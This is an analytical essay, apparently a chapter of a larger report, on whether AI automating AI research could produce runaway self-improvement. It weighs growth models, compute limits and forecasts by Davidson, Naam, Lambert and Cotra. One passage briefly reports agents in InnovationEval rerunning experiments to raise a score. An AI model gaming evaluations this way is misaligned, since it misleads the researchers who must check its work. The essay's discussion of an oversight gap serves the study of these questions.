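An agent's work is worth less if an expert has to check all of it. Suppose agents submit ten reports, only one of which contains a real advance, and a researcher needs two days to check each. Checking them all takes 20 days. If the researcher could have made the advance alone in 15 days, using the agents wasted five days of the researcher's time, even though the agents did all the engineering. If each check took half a day, checking all ten reports would take only five days.

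Even a confident report can be misleading, so a researcher has to check the records of each experiment as well as the conclusions, which takes longer. The reruns in InnovationEval matter for this reason, even though they fooled nobody at Epoch. In the Kirgis study, the agents did not hide or misrepresent experiments, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The difference may be that the agents in InnovationEval were trying to raise a score, while those in the Kirgis study were writing a paper.

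Automatic tests only partly replace human review. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. AI reviewers could further reduce the need for human review if they reliably separated good research from bad. Both papers in the Kirgis study were bad, so the mostly negative reviews might reflect either good judgment or a habit of rejecting everything.

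### Fast improvement and partial automation

These failures may not last. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. Owen and Bye also expect their result to become outdated quickly, since models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

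The newest models still fall short on real work. In February, Anson Ho of Epoch tried to automate his own job with AI, which failed every task. By October, the best models met 65% of the requirements in Hong and colleagues' larger test, which included planning research projects. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November, none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

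AI can speed up research well before it can do the whole job. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled while people were still directing the most important work. METR's small pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times between models released about four months apart. Making a script faster is an unusually well-defined goal, so the gain may be smaller on open-ended research.

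However, Amdahl's law implies that the time people still spend judging and choosing limits the speed-up. Making experiments easier to run might raise that limit by reducing the need for good judgment. A researcher who can test 50 ideas doesn't need to know in advance which one will work, provided there are enough chips to run the tests and a clear score to compare the results.

How much the agents' failures matter depends on how much AI progress comes from original ideas and how much comes from testing many small improvements. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know the balance at the leading companies. If small improvements are enough, today's agents are closer to automating AI research than their rejected papers suggest.

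Forecasts differ widely, partly for this reason. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR described a simple model that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. In November, Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings at Anthropic put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

### Tracking automation task by task

A single percentage for how much of AI research is automated would hide which tasks still need people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* divides the work into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It notes that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and neglect the choice of ideas. Epoch takes the task-by-task approach on a small scale by repeatedly testing AI on Epoch's own work. It holds AI to the same standard as its employees, so a task counts as automated only when Epoch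 would accept the result.

The paper also proposes measurements that only companies can make, such as how researchers divide their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and what AI systems are allowed to do without asking. If agents were replacing researchers, people should spend less time on each stage of research while the amount of good research held steady or grew. The time records would also show whether researchers had only moved from writing code to checking it.

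Some of the easier measurements could mislead on their own. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff. It should rise as AI replaces people, but it would also rise if a company bought more chips for other reasons. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold each year, so a higher capital share there would be weak evidence of automation. The number of researchers is also ambiguous, since a company might hire more people because AI has made each of them more productive.

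The paper therefore recommends considering several measures together and tracking oversight as well as automation. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. If AI made more of the important decisions and companies also found more defects in its work, the gap would probably be widening. Companies could count the AI errors that reviewers missed in past projects, though this takes much more effort than counting staff or chips. Since much of this information is commercially sensitive, the paper suggests that companies report it confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry-wide totals.

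## Whether gains in AI software can outrun growing difficulty

The fourth premise requires that better AI software speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Nobody yet knows whether it would. Estimates of the deciding ratio, r, fall on both sides of 1. The answer also depends on how much of the research AI does. While people still do an important part of it, the feedback loop is probably too weak to sustain its own acceleration, though it has been getting stronger.

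### The standard growth model

Most of this debate uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces growth. For AI it reads:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software. It doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

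The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the pace of discovery. In practice, some researchers pursue the same ideas, so the gain is smaller. With λ = 0.6, doubling their number multiplies the pace by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate:

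growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

With β = 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of A falls by 29% every time A doubles. To keep that rate steady with these values of λ and β, a company would need 78% more researchers for each doubling. Economists have found that steady progress in industries from farming to computer chips has also required more and more research.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. A company with a fixed stock of chips, C, can run twice as many AI researchers once its software is twice as efficient, so L = C · A. Substituting this into the last equation gives:

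growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

As the software improves, its growth rate rises if r = λ/β is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

Counting researchers gives the same result. When A doubles, the company has twice as much labour, but it needs 2^(1/r) times as much to keep growth steady through that doubling. If r is 1.2, it needs only 1.78 times as much, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much, so progress slows down.

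Here r always means λ/β. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord instead uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent of A in the equation for dA/dt once AI does the research. Both quantities are greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

### How much difference r makes

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months and λ is 0.6. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold.

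| β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 times as long | 15 months | 100 months | No finite total |
| 0.6 | 1 | The same | 6 months | 60 months | No finite total |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times as long | 3.2 months | 45 months | About 90 months |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.81 times as long | 4 weeks | 28 months | About 32 months |

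The last column is the sum of an endless series of shrinking times. For r = 1.2, the total is 6/(1 − 0.933), or about 90 months, by which time the equation gives infinitely efficient software. The equation must stop applying before then, because training a model takes at least some computation. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without approaching infinity at a fixed date, and that growth which does approach it is harder to get than in models like this one, partly because each round of the feedback loop takes time.

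Crossing the threshold need not feel like an explosion. With r at 1.2, a thousandfold improvement takes 45 months, compared with 60 months without acceleration. A company might struggle to notice that difference for the first year or two. But with r at 2, the tenth doubling takes four weeks. We therefore need a fairly precise estimate of r, which the available data do not allow.

### Estimating r from past progress

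If software has been improving at a steady rate, the extra labour must have just offset the growing difficulty. In the equation, that means λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives a simple formula:

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

Researchers can therefore estimate r from how fast software has improved and how fast the research effort behind it has grown, without knowing λ or β separately. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes the best-known case that software has improved faster than research effort has grown. It collects measurements of software progress from several fields and draws heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

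| What researchers measured | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Training image recognition systems, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14) |
| Training translation systems | 4 to 6 months |
| Training systems to play Go | 4 months |
| Cost of running language models, from late 2021 | 3.6 months |
| Training systems to play the video game Dota | 25 days |

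The translation and game figures are rougher and cover short periods. Cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for part of the fall in the cost of running language models, so 3.6 months is probably too fast for software alone. The 8-month figure is probably too slow, because it leaves out improvements made after a model's main training. Eth and Davidson settle on about six months for language models, between the two figures. Outside AI, close to half of all families of algorithms have barely improved in decades, so researchers can't count on rapid progress.

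A doubling every six months is a fourfold gain each year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If research effort tripled each year, r would be ln 4/ln 3, or about 1.3. If it only doubled, r would be 2. With a doubling time of eight months and effort tripling each year, r would be about 0.95, which would reverse the conclusion.

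More recent measurements have not narrowed the range. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected run from a 1.5-fold gain a year, for the basic training of small models, to a tenfold gain for all software improvements together. With effort tripling each year, the lowest gives an r of 0.4 and the highest an r of 2.1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives separate estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and their ranges also fall on both sides of 1.

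Researchers usually can't observe software progress directly, so they attribute to it whatever improvement extra computing power does not explain. If they misjudge how much computing power a company used, their measurement of A will be wrong too, and companies have published little about training since 2024. Measures of efficiency also leave out new abilities. Eth and Davidson point out that turning GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT made it much more useful, but nobody knows how many doublings that should count as. If such gains are large, r is higher than estimates based on efficiency data.

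Measurements of research effort are no better. Staff counts include salespeople and give a new graduate the same weight as a leading scientist. They also leave out the compute used for experiments, which has been growing quickly. If a missing input grew faster than the staff, the estimate of r is too high. AI labour has recently become such an input. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

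The formula also assumes steady growth. That growth may have ended at Anthropic, where METR estimated that models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Even a perfect estimate for the past would describe only human researchers, and AI researchers might duplicate one another's work more or less than people do.

Ho and Whitfill find the evidence for an r above 1 suggestive but very uncertain, and recommend experiments to measure r. A commenter on their post suggested instead studying the obstacles to automating research, such as how well models generalise and whether they can keep learning on the job. That would help test the third premise, but even if AI overcame all those obstacles, each new idea could still take longer to discover than the last.

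### The forecast of three years' progress in one

Davidson and Tom Houlden used the growth model to make a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They give about a 60% chance that gains in AI software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

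These odds apply only after AI has completely taken over the research. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much labour. They also assume that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal. In autumn 2026 people were still directing the most important research at Anthropic, so the forecast did not yet apply.

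The model has three main inputs, each with a wide range:

- **The initial jump.** Full automation makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. This is far less than 900 because researchers would have no more chips for experiments. It rests partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates for overall AI progress ran from 2 to 20 times.
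- **The returns to research.** After the jump, r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This allows for limited experiment compute, which lowers r, and for AI researchers getting smarter as well as more numerous, which raises it.
- **The room for improvement.** Software can become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden estimate that matching the efficiency of human learning would account for a factor of 10,000, and say that the rest involves a fair amount of guesswork.

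The headline figure depends at least as much on the initial jump as on r. In the model, software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so six years of software progress count as three years of overall progress. A sixfold jump would therefore be enough to produce three years of overall progress in one year if the new pace held. Progress would not have to accelerate after the jump, as long as it did not slow much. The range of 2 to 32 for the jump implies about a 60% chance that it is at least sixfold.

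The acceleration may also be short. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. With their median values, r starts at 1.2 and drops to 1 after about five doublings, when the software is roughly 40 times as efficient as at the start. Progress then slows, though from a much faster pace than today's. Making ten years of progress in one year is less likely because it requires both a high r and a distant limit.

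Other writers have expected much more or much less. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that an intelligence explosion could take anything from years to seconds. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency. Davidson and Houlden think their answer is roughly right but "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". Their caution is reasonable because five people's guesses about an unprecedented workforce are weak evidence for the jump, and the range for r already includes the possibility that progress fizzles out.

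### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very fast by the standards of other technologies, but argues that even fully autonomous self-improvement would not necessarily lead to runaway progress.

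Smith (2026) summarises the reasoning in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* as follows. In OpenAI's data, agents complete only short pieces of research. Because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability produces a smaller gain in research speed, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and chips. In September, Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

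The last point has held up least well, because METR's estimate for Anthropic appeared six weeks later. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found in November that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress had become more expensive. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Rising difficulty does not by itself show that the loop is too weak. Eth and Davidson accept that β is above zero, which in the growth model means that ideas get harder to find. Steady progress then requires exponentially growing effort, whether r is 0.5 or 2. The loop can still sustain itself if AI labour grows fast enough to supply that effort. Naam therefore also needs an estimate of the feedback's strength, which is the hardest quantity to measure.

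Naam addresses λ in his second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), where he doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe supports his view. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people had already competed. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. For people, each 1% of extra speed cost about $2,500 of labour, and further spending kept producing gains for longer.

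The agents' results came from a single run on one task. They also don't show whether the agents duplicated one another's work or had used up the ideas they could find. A better model might find more ideas, in which case the plateau would rise with each generation.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the recent results in mathematics. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and then to make a great deal of progress in a single year. He thinks much of AI research, like much of mathematics, rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He also says AI already works at about ten times human speed. This matters for λ because one researcher who thinks ten times as fast wastes less effort than ten researchers who keep having the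 same idea.

Patel's comparison is a good argument for a large initial jump. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after that, because AI has been solving famous open problems for only a few months. We don't yet know whether AI's second year in mathematics will be as productive as its first, when many problems that suited it were still unsolved.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, agrees that models are improving the process that builds them, but expects friction to offset much of the gain. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that a runaway loop must be closed, amplify itself, and keep running without losing efficiency. He doubts that AI development will meet these conditions.

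One argument is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in getting there without making the model worse at something else. He remembers similar excitement about software that designed neural networks automatically when he was a PhD student between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his job.

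Lambert also expects the returns from adding agents to diminish quickly. A researcher with three or four agents gains a lot. Some can make good use of 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 worthwhile tasks every day, and Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem. Finally, people will keep arguing over which projects get billions of dollars' worth of chips, and AI can do little to speed up those arguments.

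In the growth model, the first objection means that L is smaller than C · A, because people still do part of the work. The second means that λ is low. If λ were 0.3 and β stayed at 0.5, r would be 0.6 and progress would slow. So Lambert and Davidson could agree on the equation and still expect very different futures.

Lambert predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. This is hard to test because the shape of the curve depends on the measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by roughly the same number of points each time effective compute doubles. A straight line on that index would therefore mean fast, exponential growth in efficiency, but at a constant percentage rate.

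Lambert (2026) had not changed his mind by September 2026, when thousands of agents were working at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Where I stand on RSI*, he mostly sees AI as a way to sustain progress while the cost of each improvement rises exponentially. He warns against mistaking the benefits of spending more on running models for the results of self-improvement. He would take a runaway loop more seriously if AI made foundational breakthroughs that required imagination, and he is unsure whether the companies have already seen some in private.

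The bottleneck he stresses most is human understanding. He expects designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster soon, but not forming hypotheses or building intuition. This is a strong argument about the next few years, but it weakens if AI systems can use results that no person understands, which is the case Davidson and Houlden modelled.

### Measuring the loop while people are still in it

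Nine economists tried to measure how strong the feedback is now, before full automation. The first version of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, appeared in July 2026. Instead of assuming that AI labour grows in step with software, they break the loop into three links and multiply them:

loop strength = r × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from software)

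Each link is the percentage rise in one quantity caused by a 1% rise in another. If the product of the links is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining. In the standard model, the last two links multiply to 1 when AI does all the research, so the whole product equals r.

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1, since software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. For the third link, they use Epoch AI's data, which imply that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. The loop can then sustain itself only if those 4.5 points double the company's research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet this condition.

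The middle link is the most uncertain, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate it only roughly. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped engineers up. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. That figure is probably too high, but even so, spread over 16 points it is a gain of 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

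This calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. With a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, the range in METR's survey of technical workers, each point adds only 2% to 4%, and the loop is about 3.5 to 7 times too weak to sustain itself. But if software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7% per point. The fourfold gain would then mean that the loop was already self-sustaining.

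Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the middle link from spending. They treat a better model as equivalent to more copies of the old one, and older research implies that one ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more copies. How much those copies add to research depends on the share of the research budget spent running AI. If that share were a tenth, each point would add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, and the loop would be 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. That matches Naam's range, and Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses the Cunningham paper's model. By this method, with r at 1, the loop could sustain itself only if running AI took up at least half of the research budget.

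Naam and Davidson disagree less than they seem to, because much of their disagreement concerns different stages of automation. A feedback loop that is several times too weak to sustain itself while AI accounts for a small part of the budget could do so once AI does nearly everything, provided that r is then above 1.

The middle link already seems to be growing. Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next step in AI research with those of its researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Mythos Preview made it 64% of the time in April 2026. An average since February 2025 will hide a recent rise.

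METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. If agents doubled researchers' productivity once and the next generation of models added nothing, progress would jump to a higher speed and then stay there or slow down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws a similar distinction with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements large enough to keep the process growing. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

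### Growth that speeds up and then stalls

A loop that passes the threshold can later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think it likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient reduces the total computing power needed by 45%, but by Amdahl's law, further improvements to it can't bring the reduction above 50%.

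Some parts of training also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double that share. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where improvements are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster. New model designs are harder to check, so they may limit overall progress.

Two other feedback loops could strengthen the main one. More efficient ways of running models let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. In the economists' model, these loops add to the main one, so together they could pass the threshold even if none could alone. The revenue loop takes longer and isn't part of a purely software explosion. The efficiency loop looks weak for now, because METR's agents gained so little from extra spending.

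In METR's note on the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill describe their calibration as very loose and meant as a first draft. They think several bottlenecks could make an acceleration fizzle out but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that "we cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

AI companies could reduce this uncertainty without revealing how their models work. The economists ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. When the paper came out, the economists could find no public figure for the share of research spending used to run AI.

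## Limits set by computing power and time

The fifth premise requires that no other input halts the loop. Computing power is the most likely obstacle, because AI researchers can't test their ideas without it. A shortage of chips would make millions of AI researchers less useful than they sound, but nobody knows whether it would slow progress somewhat or cap it. The time that experiments and training runs take almost certainly rules out growth towards infinity by a fixed date, but not progress many times faster than today's.

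### Why researchers need chips as well as ideas

Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change will improve a model, so they train one version with the change and one without, and compare them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only a tenth of its research and development compute on the final training of models it released, and the rest on experiments. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

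Suppose a company's final training run uses 100 units of computing power, and the company has another 900 for experiments. It could test either 900 ideas at a hundredth of full scale or nine ideas at full scale. A thousand times as many researchers might choose better ideas and abandon bad runs sooner, but they could not run more tests unless they also reduced the computing power each one needs.

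The limit on computing power matters less if small tests are a good guide to large models. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes research at the University of Chicago's XLab that suggests small tests are often a poor guide. The algorithmic improvements that helped most at large scale were roughly the ones that took the most compute to find and validate.

AI systems that do research need chips to run, and so do their experiments, so a company has to divide its chips between the two. Chips seem to have become scarcer. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of renting computing power used to fall by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Customers' growing use of coding agents could explain that rise as easily as research could.

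### Two ways to combine labour and compute

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine. The usual one in this debate, with labour and compute given equal weight, is:

speed = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Speed is the pace of software progress, L is research labour and C is experiment compute, each measured as a multiple of its present level. ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker.

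When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, speed = L^0.5 × C^0.5. With chips fixed, adding labour always increases the speed, but each added unit increases it by less. Four times the labour doubles the speed, and 100 times the labour multiplies it by ten.

When σ is 0.5, scarce compute limits how much extra labour can speed up research. Four times the labour makes research 1.6 times as fast, 100 times makes it 1.98 times as fast, and no amount can make it more than twice as fast.

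| Labour, with chips fixed | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6 | 3.9 | 2 |
| 10,000 times | 100 | 15 | 5.3 | 2 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

The question is hard to settle from experience so far because, as the top row shows, a company whose researchers had become four times as productive would see nearly the same speed in every column. The speeds differ much only after labour has grown far more than it ever has.

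Estimates of σ from the rest of the economy are mostly below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, gives a range equivalent to about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap AI software progress at between 2 and 100 times its present speed. Critics at Epoch AI had used 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing.

The value of σ also changes what the growth model requires of r, the returns to software research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips:

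- If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as in the model without compute.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research has to exceed 1. With a share of one half, r would have to be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, no value of r is enough unless new ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

In the Cobb-Douglas case, r depends heavily on labour's share of research spending. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of that spending, leaving one third for labour. Multiplying their estimates of r by one third puts all of them below 1.

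### Why one dataset gives two answers

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ at the AI companies. They collected data on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they could examine how far the companies had shifted from people to chips. One version of the calculation gave an estimate of 2.58, which would make compute and labour easy substitutes. Another version gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

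One version counts raw computing power as the input, while the other counts near-frontier experiments, meaning tests close in size to the company's largest models.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of computing power falls to a quarter, and a company responds by buying 16 times as much of it for each researcher. The company seems very willing to substitute chips for people, and σ comes out at 2. But suppose its largest model has also become 16 times as big, so that a full-scale experiment needs 16 times as much computing power and costs four times as much as before. The company still runs the same number of these experiments for each researcher. Measured in full-scale experiments, σ is zero, because the price rose fourfold and the mix did not change.

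The data are too weak to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that nine tenths of OpenAI's compute went to experiments suggests a very different split, though the two figures may define training differently.

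A wrong ratio would not affect σ if the ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate based on frontier experiments could be "badly wrong". Their assumption implies that every company could run the same number of frontier experiments every year for a decade, although the calculation depends on how that number changes.

Later work has not settled the matter. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive. A month later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledged that limited compute for experiments could block an explosion but left this limit out of its model.

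Companies could learn more about how progress depends on labour and compute by giving research teams random amounts of each, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper approach of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. METR's trials are a reason to treat the answers cautiously, but managers do at least decide how to divide these resources in their daily work.

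### Whether better algorithms make experiments cheap enough

Davidson's main reply to the compute objection is that researchers need experiments rather than chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow together without any new chips. In the Cobb-Douglas model, this removes the penalty completely, so an r above 1 is again enough for an explosion.

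This reply fails if researchers have to experiment at close to the scale of their best models. The company with 900 units for experiments and a 100-unit training run can run nine full-scale tests. After its efficiency doubles, it can rebuild its old best model with 50 units, so it could run 18 tests at that scale. But it will want to spend all 100 units on a better model, and it can still run only nine tests of that size.

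Davidson points out that for years training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer near-frontier experiments have been possible. If such experiments were a tight bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it doesn't seem to have. This is the best evidence against the objection because it comes from AI research rather than from factories.

However, some of that algorithmic progress may have depended on training runs getting larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that better pretraining algorithms have improved efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements may help only when a company has a lot of compute. In that case, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would run out of usable improvements sooner than past progress suggests. Alternatively, researchers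 may have found algorithms that suit big models because they expected to have more chips every year, and with a fixed stock they would look for different ones.

The caps in the table also apply only to research at a given moment. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, a LessWrong post, explains that the formula is static, while an explosion depends on whether accumulated ideas make the same chips more productive later. A low σ would still be a serious obstacle, but we can't tell whether it would prevent an explosion without estimating that effect.

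Davidson also doubts that estimates from manufacturing carry over, since they measure what happens when a factory gets more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median answer was six times, already above the cap of 5.7 for a σ of 0.71, though eight guesses can't rule out that σ.

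His own best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1. If so, limited compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but could stop it later. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. The range is wide because little is known about σ.

### What a doubling of progress implies about labour

METR's assessment of Anthropic offers another way to study compute and labour. In November 2026, Cotra worked through how much AI must have sped up the researchers if it has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

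Cotra first separates algorithms from training compute. Suppose each used to contribute 50 points of progress a year. If the total doubles from 100 to 200 while compute still contributes 50, algorithms have to contribute 150, three times as much as before. If algorithms had originally contributed 67 points and compute 33, algorithms would need to contribute 167, or 2.5 times as much. Cotra therefore puts the speed-up in algorithmic progress at about 2.5 to 3 times. She widens this to 2 to 3 because METR's doubling is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

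Next, she assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in the Cobb-Douglas function. If compute stays on its old trend, the labour speed-up has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Finally, she accounts for faster progress using up the easier ideas sooner. She suggests that after several months of faster progress, the necessary labour speed-up might be about 10 times.

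Cotra compares a labour speed-up of 10 to a time warp in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day outside. She notes that 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, though that figure came from informal polls.

The answer is very sensitive to the first two steps. The table below assumes that compute and algorithms would contribute equally without AI. An overall speed-up of 2 means that AI caused all of a doubling in pace. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 15 to 29 points a year, the pace without it would be about 18 points, for a speed-up of 29/18, or 1.6. The same calculation for a 1.4-fold acceleration gives 1.3. The last three columns cover the range of labour exponents that Greenblatt considered plausible.

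| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour speed-up, exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 14 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 9 | 39 |

Even the smallest of these figures means researchers are working twice as fast. Cotra is therefore right about the main point, that labour must have sped up more than overall progress did, but a precise figure of 10 isn't justified.

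Her assumption that compute grew as before may also be wrong. If Anthropic had twice as many chips for experiments as its old trend implied, the labour speed-up needed for a threefold gain in algorithms would fall from 9 to 4.5. Todd suggested in the spring that an unusually large training run might explain the jump in ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which cost about five times as much to use as earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also raised this possibility, and said the pace might then slow again. But METR judged from internal records that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and those records are much better evidence than the model's price.

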